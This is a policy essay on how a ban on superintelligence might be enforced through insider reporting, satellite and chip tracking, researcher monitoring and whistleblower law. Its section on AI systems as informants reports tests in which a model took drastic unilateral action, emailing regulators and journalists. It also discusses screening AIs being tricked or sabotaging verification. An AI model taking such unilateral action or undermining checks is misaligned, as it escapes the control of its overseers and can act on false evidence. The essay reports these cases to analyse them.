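A rough calculation shows how much vetting can reduce the chance of a report. Suppose that one AI researcher in ten has a 10 per cent chance each year of reporting a secret project, and that the other nine would never report it. A team of 150 researchers chosen at random would have a 98 per cent chance of producing a report within three years. If the organisers screen out nine of every ten potential reporters, the chance falls to 36 per cent. If they screen out all of them, it falls to zero, however large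 the team is.

Such screening would take time and might exclude skilled people. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* considers how to keep a secret American AI project secure and treats people as the most likely source of leaks. Background checks can take months or years. A government that set out to cheat just before a ban began would have to choose between starting late and using a less reliable team. The small pool of top researchers makes the choice harder, because a project that turned down an unreliable expert might not find anyone as good.

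Ordinary background checks also screen for the wrong things, such as debts, foreign contacts or a history of breaking rules. A researcher could pass them and still become convinced halfway through a project that it might kill everyone. Organisers would have to ask candidates for their views on the dangers of superintelligence, and a candidate who wanted to join in order to report the project would know what to answer.

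Compartmentalisation reduces N without reducing the number of staff. AI Frontiers describes the sealed facilities where defence organisations already handle highly classified material. Guards control who enters, phones and USB drives are banned from certain zones, computers have no connection to outside networks, and few people can enter more than one working area. A project run this way might employ 1,254 people, of whom only 40 understood that it was violating the ban. If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of a report within three years would then be about 11 per cent instead of 98 per cent.

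Such secrecy would be hard to maintain in AI development. The people who write the training code have to know how large the run is, and the draft's limit is a single number of FLOP, so they can work out whether the run is legal. Staff at a hidden data centre can tell that it is hidden. Compartments are much better at concealing what a model is for or who is directing the project. They also slow the work, because researchers can't learn from experiments they aren't told about, and a longer project leaves more time for a leak.

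Even very strict security can fail without its managers noticing. The Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 leaks. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, notes that officials writing the project's internal history in 1944 still wrongly believed that foreign espionage had failed.

Patriotism may protect a secret project better than guards do. The organisers would probably tell recruits that the rival country was cheating and that their own had to keep up. Recruits could not easily check this, and those who believed it would see reporting as helping an enemy that had already broken the agreement. Because the whole staff would hear the same story, hiring more people would raise the chance of a report less than if each person decided independently. A verification body could weaken the story by showing each side convincing evidence that the other was complying.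 Better chip monitoring in China might therefore make American insiders more likely to report, and better monitoring in the United States might do the same for Chinese insiders.

A ban would also change who does this kind of research. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If tens of thousands of people now have the relevant skills, a cut of that size might leave a few hundred or a few thousand of them working illegally. This would help the ban as a whole but make informants harder to find. The people who remained would be those least concerned about the law or the danger, and most of those who would have reported a violation would already have left the field.

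This applies mainly to private researchers. A government can tell its project staff that the work is lawful and secret, so they would not see themselves as criminals. That might make them easier to recruit, but some of them would be law-abiding people who could change their minds on learning that the work is a crime. Scher suggests that world leaders should announce in advance that taking part in a covert project is a serious offence, even on a superior's orders. A leader who had said this publicly would find it awkward to order a secret project. CIA director James Schlesinger set a precedent in 1973 when he instructed all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

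Harsher penalties could discourage reporting once a project is running. *Article IX* suggests that states might consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. This would probably deter some people from joining. But anyone who joined anyway would be confessing to that crime by reporting the project, and so would have good reason to keep quiet unless the law exempted people who came forward.

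### How long a covert project would take

Time matters as much as headcount in the formula, and limits on chips affect how long a project takes. The most detailed public attempt to estimate how fast a covert project could move is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. In its recommended path, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, and many companies move slowly towards superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. Plan A is less strict than a ban but faces the same problem of hidden projects.

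One branch of the scenario follows a covert Chinese project with about 500,000 H100 equivalents. Built from H100s, its cluster would use as much electricity as ten fair-sized towns, though newer chips need less power for the same work. In this scenario the world has around 200 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, so the project has only about 0.25 per cent of the total. The forecasters think a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the deal, could get between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Their median is about 1.5 million H100 equivalents before any allowance for detection.

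A reader of the scenario questioned how slowly the covert project moves. Without a deal, companies in the scenario would reach superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause starts. By this reader's calculation, the covert project needs until about 2044, even though it can use everyone else's research, all of which is public. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power is the main driver of progress and that the covert project has far less of it. The group's plan tries to limit how much cheaters gain from better algorithms by letting permitted projects advance mostly through more chips.

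If the forecasters are right, limits on chips make informants much more useful. A lean project of 150 people with p at 1 in 1,000 has a 36 per cent chance of exposure in three years but 78 per cent in ten. With 500 people and ten years, a 95 per cent chance requires only about 1 insider in 1,700 to report each year. This calculation overstates the chance of exposure, because someone who has kept quiet for nine years is less likely than a newcomer to talk in the tenth. But a long project also has to replace staff who retire or fall out with their bosses, and it has to trust each replacement. Another reader believed that most AI chips break down after about five years of use, so a ten-year project might need a secret supplier as well as a secret stockpile.

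The forecasters think a project of this size would very likely be caught, but they are less sure of this than of other parts of their argument. They expect much more certainty by 2040, when they assume there will be better lie detectors and ways to monitor AI work without exposing company secrets. In *Plan A*, a list of research that the scenario still needs, Larsen (2026) says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Reliable lie detectors do not exist yet. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, even though scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

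A commenter on the scenario proposed destroying the supply chain for advanced chips instead, and thought spies would then be more than 70 per cent likely to discover a covert project. The commenter argued that neither superpower would try one, because both would be truly afraid of AI and a discovered project would probably be bombed. Another reader replied that countries afraid of AI would still be tempted to cheat, since each could gain an advantage from a system slightly more powerful than the agreement allows.

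The 70 per cent chance of detection by spies is a guess. If spying and whistleblowing were independent, combining it with the 36 per cent chance that an insider reports would give an 81 per cent chance of detection. The true figure would be lower, because spies often recruit the same insiders who might report. A project vetted so carefully that nobody reports it will also contain few people whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

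A strict ban needs a higher chance of detection than Plan A does, because a missed project matters more when no one else is developing AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the scenario, report that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones, but under a ban there would be no open projects to outpace it. The AI Futures Project made a similar point about a complete shutdown. It said a hidden project with 100,000 chips would confer little advantage in Plan A, but if everyone else had stopped, the project might improve its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred over a decade and get within a few years of automating AI research.

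### How automation removes witnesses

All these calculations assume that people do the research. AI companies are trying to automate it, and there would be fewer possible informants if they succeeded.

Faster research would help a violator even if the team stayed the same size. If AI tools let a lean project of 150 people finish in eighteen months instead of three years, they would halve the number of person-years in which someone might talk. With p at 1 in 1,000, the chance of a report would fall from 36 per cent to 20 per cent.

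How much time AI would save is uncertain. According to Scher, no public evidence settles how much a shortage of chips slows frontier research, and studies of automated research have reached different conclusions about it. If chips are the main limit, replacing scientists with AI would remove witnesses from a covert project without speeding it up much.

People were still important to AI research when Scher wrote in 2026, but Scher expects AI systems to do substantially more of it within several years. By the time a ban is in force, they will probably be doing a large share of the research and perhaps all of it. AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers, particularly small models that run on ordinary computers. But inspectors could monitor AI systems far more closely than would be acceptable with people, for example by reading everything a model does on a declared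 chip.

Baker and colleagues expect even an automated project to need leaders and data-centre workers, who would be the remaining witnesses. If 15 people know what is going on, the chance of a report in three years is about 4 per cent with p at 1 in 1,000. But a project that replaces its scientists with AI needs more chips and so a bigger data centre. That takes more electricians and equipment, and makes the project easier to detect through chip tracking or power use. The staff who are left would also see only a building full of machines, and would not realise that anything was wrong unless they knew the building was undeclared.

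The most dangerous combination would be AI that can do research well on very few chips. A project would then need neither construction workers nor scientists, and one person might run it at home. Informants could do almost nothing about this. Scher's list therefore includes measures to stop anyone from developing AI systems that can do AI research, and to stop any existing ones from spreading. Limiting how capable the available models are at AI research would mean that projects still need human researchers, who could report a violation.

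### Could AI systems report violations?

If AI systems replace potential whistleblowers, they might also report violations themselves. A developer could train models to recognise forbidden AI research and report it to the verification body, so that each copy working on a secret project would be a possible informant.

Some models have reported apparent wrongdoing without being trained specifically to do so. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests in which the model had tools such as email, was told to act boldly, and found evidence of serious misconduct, such as a company falsifying drug-trial data. It often took drastic action, including messaging regulators and journalists. The tests show that a model can do this, but they are weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use, because the situations were artificial and the instructions encouraged initiative.

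A violator could retrain the model to stop reporting. Baker and colleagues point out that whoever does this work would know exactly why the organisers want the behaviour removed. Training models to report would therefore add a human witness even if the models never sent a message. But that witness might be an engineer the project had already vetted, and at a p of 1 in 1,000, one more person makes hardly any difference.

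A violator could also leave the model unchanged but isolate it from outside networks. According to AI Frontiers, a secret national AI project would probably run its own servers with no connection to the outside world. A model there could not email anyone outside the project. It could refuse to work or warn the staff, which might persuade one of them to act, but a person would still have to make the report.

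Copies of the same model would also tend to make the same decision, so a thousand copies working as researchers would not provide a thousand independent chances of a report. Once the organisers found instructions that kept one copy quiet, they could use the same instructions on the others.

False reports would also be a serious problem. A model cannot easily check whether the project it has been shown is real, so anyone wanting to embarrass a rival could show it fake evidence of a secret laboratory until it reported one. Honest users would have reason to distrust a system that might contact a foreign-run organisation because of a misunderstanding. Governments would worry about who had decided what the models should report. Neither China nor the United States would want the other's models inside its companies informing an agency that the other helped to run.

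These problems are smaller when everyone knows that the AI is checking. Scher proposes that known AI companies have an AI system screen their code, experiment logs and research documents and tell inspectors only whether it found possible restricted research, so that commercial secrets stay private. A company could accept this as a condition of its licence, and a person would investigate each warning before accusing anyone. Inspectors would still need to check that the system saw all the code, that nobody had tricked it with misleading instructions, and that it was not trying to sabotage verification.

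## What people outside a project could notice

People who have never worked on a secret project could still notice signs of one. Such a project needs a building, electricity, chips and scientists, and outsiders can sometimes see it acquire them.

| Trace | Who might notice | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, power use and cooling | Neighbours, local officials, power companies, satellite analysts | A hidden data centre |
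| Chip purchases that don't add up | Customs officers, dealers, banks, journalists, investors | Chips on their way to a hidden data centre |
| Unusual hiring | Universities, former colleagues, people who turned down an offer | A secret project of any size |
| Researchers who drop out of sight | Co-authors, conference organisers, readers of journals | Banned research, or recruitment for a larger project |

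Outsiders are much less likely to notice forbidden training in a declared data centre, because they can't see what the chips are computing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a site's electricity use could give a rough estimate of how much computation it does, but that such estimates would probably catch only large violations.

### Finding data centres from above

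Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers usually start their search with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. The New York Times, for example, alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of the right county for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings and compared them with an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

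An AI data centre looks different from a warehouse because it has cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. Local permits add details that images can't show. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit, which may list the number of generators and their power.

To estimate a site's size, the researchers count the cooling units and work out how much heat each can remove from its type, fans and floor area. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so they can then calculate how much power the computers could draw:

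IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow listed in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

Epoch's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of other figures, where it had any to compare with. But Epoch had adjusted its model to fit those figures, so the errors at a new site could be larger. It expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 MW would probably be between about 70 and 140 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and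 got an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

The bigger problem is missing sites. Epoch estimates that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power in December 2026, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of the rest is probably missing because Epoch concentrates on the largest sites and on the United States, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024, rather than because it is hidden. Still, this is the coverage a capable group achieved when few owners were trying to hide their sites.

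Epoch also warns that it may miss many sites below 100 MW, and a site of that size could run about 67,000 chips. This estimate assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, based on xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Colossus has about 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 MW. Scher thought a site with 10,000 chips would probably be easy to find, but at the same rate it would need only about 15 MW. Governments have their own satellites and can demand records from power companies, so they should do better than Epoch, though nobody has published a test of how much better.

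Satellite images are most useful for checking a known site. In April 2025 the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but images from that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. Under a ban, neighbours could report similar discrepancies between what a company has declared and what it has built.

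The Federation of American Scientists doubts that satellite images are very useful for finding unknown data centres, because many look like ordinary industrial buildings. Price is a smaller obstacle for a government. Commercial images cost from about $15 per square kilometre, so one pass over a country the size of China would cost at least $144 million. Someone would still have to decide which of the millions of buildings were suspicious, and a report from a local resident could narrow the search to one town.

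Epoch has also used its method on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). Cottier and Bye excluded similar-looking buildings with little cooling equipment and estimated that the other four could supply 286 MW to their computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs around moving fans suggested that three of the four were running. They put the computing power in use at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. They inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales, and a secret project would try to keep its chips out of such estimates.

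Thermal images might make it easier to tell whether a building is in use. SatVu, a British satellite company that sells such images, says its images of a known American data centre show which parts are active and which substations and cooling systems are under load. A violator could try to disguise the heat.

Outsiders also know little about China's data centres as a whole. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that published estimates of the country's capacity differ by a factor of 15. They counted over 24 GW across more than 1,000 facilities. The covert project in the AI Futures Project's scenario would need about 750 MW if it used H100s, roughly 3 per cent of that total. Analysts are therefore unlikely to notice it by comparing estimates of national capacity.

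### Following the chips

Chips can leave evidence because somebody has to sell, ship and pay for them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that customs officials look for chip imports that exceed what a region's declared data centres need, and that banks flag large purchases of AI hardware. American limits on chip exports to China give some idea of how well such checks work, because smugglers have a strong incentive to evade the limits.

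According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported from Nvidia. Inspectors enforcing a ban could make the same comparison using a chip register. A gap would not prove where the missing chips had gone, but inspectors would know which company to question.

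Investors have looked at Megaspeed too. Culper Research, a short seller that profits if the share prices of companies it criticises fall, published a report on Nvidia's reliance on Chinese customers. Bollwerk's *Reading the Culper Research Short Report on NVIDIA* points out that the report's main figures come from documents Culper did not write, such as Megaspeed's Singapore filings, which show that the company's balance sheet grew by $2.9 billion. Culper has a financial reason to exaggerate, but the same incentive leads it to do research that nobody else might do, and other people can check the filings.

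Open sources can reveal even small purchases. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. The chips cost $1.7 million in total and were part of much larger contracts. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

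These investigators probably found only a small part of the trade. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people over an alleged scheme to send $2.5 billion of servers to China, nearly 190 times the value of the shipments C4ADS identified. One of them, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors say the group used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). If that is true, an inspector who only counts machines could miss a diversion that a warehouse worker would recognise.

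Journalists can also get information that prosecutors hold back. The indictment did not name the Southeast Asian company through which the servers allegedly passed. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, identified it as a Bangkok firm involved in Thailand's national AI programme. Documentary makers also spent three weeks in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan meeting suppliers and middlemen, and bought a smuggled chip, according to their entry for the Online Journalism Awards.

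Smuggling investigations usually start after the chips have moved. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between April and July 2025. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 33,000 chips. A late discovery could still help enforce a ban, because a project with few chips may need years to produce anything dangerous. But customs records would not help much against an American project that bought its chips at home, or a Chinese one that used Huawei's. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by March 2026.

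### Tracking researchers

A small team doing banned research might not need a data centre or a large purchase of chips, but colleagues could notice that its members had disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took this as a sign of secret work and wrote to Stalin about it.

Rotblat's register of scientists was meant to pick up similar signs, and much of the information is now online. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has built a prototype of a similar tool, a "watchboard" to track Chinese progress towards broadly capable AI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a database of people, institutions and research, built from public sources, many of them in Chinese. It could help analysts spot or forecast important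 developments. The initial list covers about 30 organisations. The entry for Baidu's research division names its director, its partners and a large language model it helped to launch.

CSET's team chose organisations for their professional status, accomplishments, published research and stated aims, all of which a secret project would hide. Hannas and colleagues accept that they may have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory or one "hiding in plain sight". A watchboard might still help enforce a ban if analysts used it to look for changes, such as several specialists in the same subject leaving their universities within a few months.

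Thousands of honest researchers would stop publishing on restricted subjects to comply with the ban, so it would be harder to tell whether someone who stopped had joined a secret project. Employment would be a better clue. If several former AI specialists moved to the same small town to work for a company with no obvious use for them, their former colleagues would probably think it odd. A government could avoid such suspicion by giving recruits believable cover jobs or letting them work from their old laboratories.

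There would also be many false alarms. Suppose analysts follow 30,000 researchers, and 1,500 of them (5 per cent) drop out of sight each year because of illness, retirement, family or a private job. If a secret project recruits another 150 who also disappear, only about one in eleven of the missing researchers is involved in it. Inspectors could interview all 1,650 in a year, but they would question ten innocent people for every participant.

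Honest researchers would face more than an awkward interview. Somebody on sick leave might have to reveal a diagnosis to a foreign-run agency, and a researcher who had left AI altogether would have to keep reporting new jobs and addresses. The register would also be useful to spies and to anyone recruiting for a secret project, because it would list the people with the right skills and where to find them. In its 2014 report on societal verification, NTI said that states did not understand the privacy problems that come with collecting such data.

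Using only published information would limit the harm, although people may not expect anyone to combine their conference talks, employers and addresses into a single file. The verification body might do better to look for unusual movements of groups and identify individuals only when it had another reason for suspicion. That would miss more people but avoid identifying most of the 1,500 who had simply stopped publishing. The register would also have to cover Americans as thoroughly as Chinese researchers, which CSET's prototype was not meant to do.

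### How a project could stay out of sight

The smallest projects may leave no physical trace. A cluster of eight H100 equivalents, enough for about half of the innovations Barnett studied, fits in an ordinary office, and neither the power company nor a satellite analyst would have any reason to suspect it.

Larger projects would need better hiding places. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a violator might build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal. Shell companies could conceal the payments.

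For such reasons, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources only as supplements to their six layers of verification. They think a determined violator could evade both even if inspectors used them well. But they argue that hiding a project from satellites makes it more vulnerable to informants. Few companies have experience building data centres underwater, so a violator might have to involve one whose staff could report the project. Building underground or disguising the site would probably also cost more and need more accomplices than building openly.

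Hiding a data centre from satellites, for example by building it underground, takes extra workers who might report it. This is a good reason to keep using satellites even though they are easy to evade. How much it helps depends on what those workers know. A government hiding a data centre could tell tunnellers that they were digging a military bunker, or reuse a bunker it already had. The electricians who later installed far more power and cooling than a bunker needs would be better witnesses. Other governments could make reports more likely by telling the public what an AI data centre looks like inside as well as from the air.

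A violator could also avoid having a large site by using distributed training, in which many small groups of chips, called nodes, train one model together over the internet. In the simplest version, each node works on a different part of the training data, and the nodes regularly combine their changes to the model. An outsider who found one node would see only a room with a few servers.

The MIRI draft forbids splitting a training run across many small nodes, because it counts chips that work together as a single cluster. But each node could be below the limit of 16 H100 equivalents, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny any link to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of how well such networks could train large models. In response, MIRI added a memory limit to the draft, so that clusters with more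 than 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, would also have to be registered. The change is predicted to nearly double the cost of secretly training a model at the scale of today's leading ones and to require five times as many nodes, but nobody has yet run distributed training at the scales the simulation covers.

MIRI expects a network of this kind to need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and says the organisers could never guarantee that nobody would report it. If there were 20,000 nodes and each technician looked after 50, the network would need 400 technicians. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report within three years would be about 70 per cent. But that assumes the technicians know what they are maintaining. Each node would be small enough to be legal on its own, and the organisers could describe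 it as an ordinary business server. A technician who kept visiting nearly identical rooms for the same customer might become suspicious, but would need to know that linking the nodes was illegal.

A project that avoided all these traces might still reveal itself by using its model. Baker and colleagues mention unexplained economic, scientific or military advances as possible signs. These signs might appear only after the model had done harm, and a violator could delay them by using the model only for its own AI research.

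## Legal protection for people who report

People who report a secret project risk losing their jobs and savings, and if a government runs the project they may go to prison. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2040* scenario, faced a milder version of this problem when he left OpenAI in 2024. The company wanted him to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, and he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity if he refused. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little protection, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The San Francisco Public Press reports that William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that people who signed such agreements could not tell anyone they had.

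In June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts. The signatories thought advanced AI might lead to human extinction, but building it was legal, so an employee who took that fear to a regulator had no violation to report.

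A ban would close most of this gap by making the conduct illegal. An engineer who found a secret training run of 10^25 FLOP would only need good reason to think it was over the limit, and wouldn't need to convince anyone that the model was dangerous. The bill to ban superintelligence that Barrett described in September would do something similar within the United States. A ban would also give the authorities a law to enforce. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis of California's main AI law, the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a report of a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law.

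### The law in December 2026

The table compares the main laws that could protect someone inside an AI company today. The last row is a bill that Congress has not passed.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees, but not contractors | Breaches of the law | Government agencies, managers | Damages, court orders, fines of up to $10,000 |
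| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks, breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Court orders, damages, legal fees |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and contractors | Breaches of the law, substantial dangers to the public | Public bodies, managers | Reinstatement, back pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, relatives | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, the EU's AI Office | Compensation, interim court orders |
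| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | AI employees, contractors | Breaches of the law, substantial dangers | Regulators, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law written for the most powerful AI models. The law, as published by FindLaw, bars companies from punishing a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" that results from a catastrophic risk, and from using a contract to prevent such a report. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law counts only certain causes, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control.

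Earlier drafts of the bill protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Public Press notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the change, saying that companies had a fair claim to keep trade secrets and that broad protection would tempt more people to misuse it. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, had supported an early draft and called the change concerning.

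SB 53 covers dangers that have not yet done harm if they are large enough, so the Public Press's report that the law mostly protects people only after someone has been hurt seems too harsh. LawAI also points out that any employee may report a breach of the law's other rules, such as a false public statement about a model's risks. But the size of a new kind of danger is hard to judge, and LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure way to raise concerns and regular reminders of their rights.

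New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, regulates similar companies but leaves whistleblower protection to existing state law. That protection is broader than California's because it covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", which LawAI reads as including serious harm to one person. Illinois has since enacted its own law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

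The European Union protects the widest group of people. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers job applicants, board members and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and extends to colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. California does not protect relatives, which LawAI thinks matters because couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive is due to protect people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act from August 2026. The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, about nine months before that protection is due to start. Under the directive, authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

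No U.S. federal law specifically protects AI employees who report problems. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill protects people who report illegal acts or a "substantial and specific" danger, so it would have covered the signatories of the 2024 letter had they gone to the government. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could sue if the department had not decided within 180 days (Congress Docket gives a summary). Companies could not force these disputes into private arbitration. The Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends that the bill also protect people who report companies for breaking their own safety rules, a common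 complaint among people who have left OpenAI.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. If the final version leaves the amendment out, supporters will have to start again in January, because unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins. Democrats will then control both chambers, which won't necessarily hurt the bill, since half of its original sponsors were Democrats.

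The broader AI bills have given whistleblowers less attention. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June draft, included a subtitle on whistleblower protection, but Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte dropped it from the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced the following month. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disagrees slightly. It finds that any member of the public, including employees, could use the bill's confidential channel for reporting incidents, but that nothing would stop employers from firing employees who did.

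Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and there are now two stronger bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies. Neither *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares all three bills, nor the press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announcing the SAFE AI Act mentions whistleblower protection. Both are summaries, so this is only weak evidence that the bills lack it. Whistleblower protection does not seem to be a priority for campaigners either. A September letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to act, but its list of minimum demands did not include protection for whistleblowers.

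### How well these laws would serve a ban

SB 53 would not cover most secret projects. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft forbids runs above 10^24, so a developer could use fifty times the ban's limit and still not be covered by SB 53. California's general whistleblower law has no compute threshold and would protect an employee of any company who reported a breach of the ban, once Congress or the state had written the ban into law. But it excludes contractors, such as a self-employed electrician at a hidden data centre or a freelance engineer.

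None of the American laws lists an international organisation among those who may receive a report. An engineer who took documents to California's attorney general would have protection, but might not have it if they went to the verification body instead. Lawmakers could fix this with a sentence in the law that implements the ban. Otherwise an insider would be safest reporting to their own government, which makes sense only if that government is not involved in the violation.

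Most people who report wrongdoing tell their employer first. *INSIDE AI #16* (2025), a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cites US Securities and Exchange Commission figures showing that about 75 per cent of the people who received the commission's awards in 2021 had already raised their concerns internally. American law encourages internal reporting by protecting it, and it often works well for ordinary safety problems. In a secret project, an internal report would warn the organisers, who could move the chips before inspectors arrived. Governments would need to tell people that suspected violations of the ban, unlike most problems, should not go to their manager.

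The usual remedies for retaliation would also work poorly. Reinstatement is of little use if inspectors have closed the project. Shares are a bigger problem because they can make up much of an engineer's pay. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the initiative's guide to good legislation, cites self-reported pay data for Anthropic engineers, with a median of about $557,000 a year and 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Courts can probably make a company return shares it withheld as punishment, though the guide recommends stating this explicitly in law. But a true report about an illegal project could make the company's shares worthless, including the whistleblower's. Laws against retaliation would not compensate for that loss, because it would not be retaliation.

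The July 2026 guide recommends several other changes that would matter under a ban:

- Foreign researchers in the United States often need their employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. The guide proposes temporary permission to remain while they pursue a claim.
- Safety testers report dangers as part of their job, and in some states an employer can argue that such reports do not count as whistleblowing. The guide would protect them explicitly.
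- Outside evaluators, former employees, job applicants and close relatives would all have protection.
- Fines would be a share of revenue. California's $10,000 fine is 0.002 per cent of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a "large" developer under SB 53.
- Managers who retaliate could face criminal charges.

Ganz and Koch support their case with a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40 per cent of detected fraud in other industries, against 16.5 per cent for internal audits. These figures leave out undetected fraud, so they do not show how often people who know about a fraud stay silent. Nobody has measured how far better laws would increase reporting from a secret AI project, but the effect could be large. If protection doubled each insider's yearly chance of reporting from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the chance of a report from a 150-person project within three years would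 rise from 36 to 59 per cent.

### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for speaking up. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one could prove the firing was retaliation, and that other employees will have noticed.

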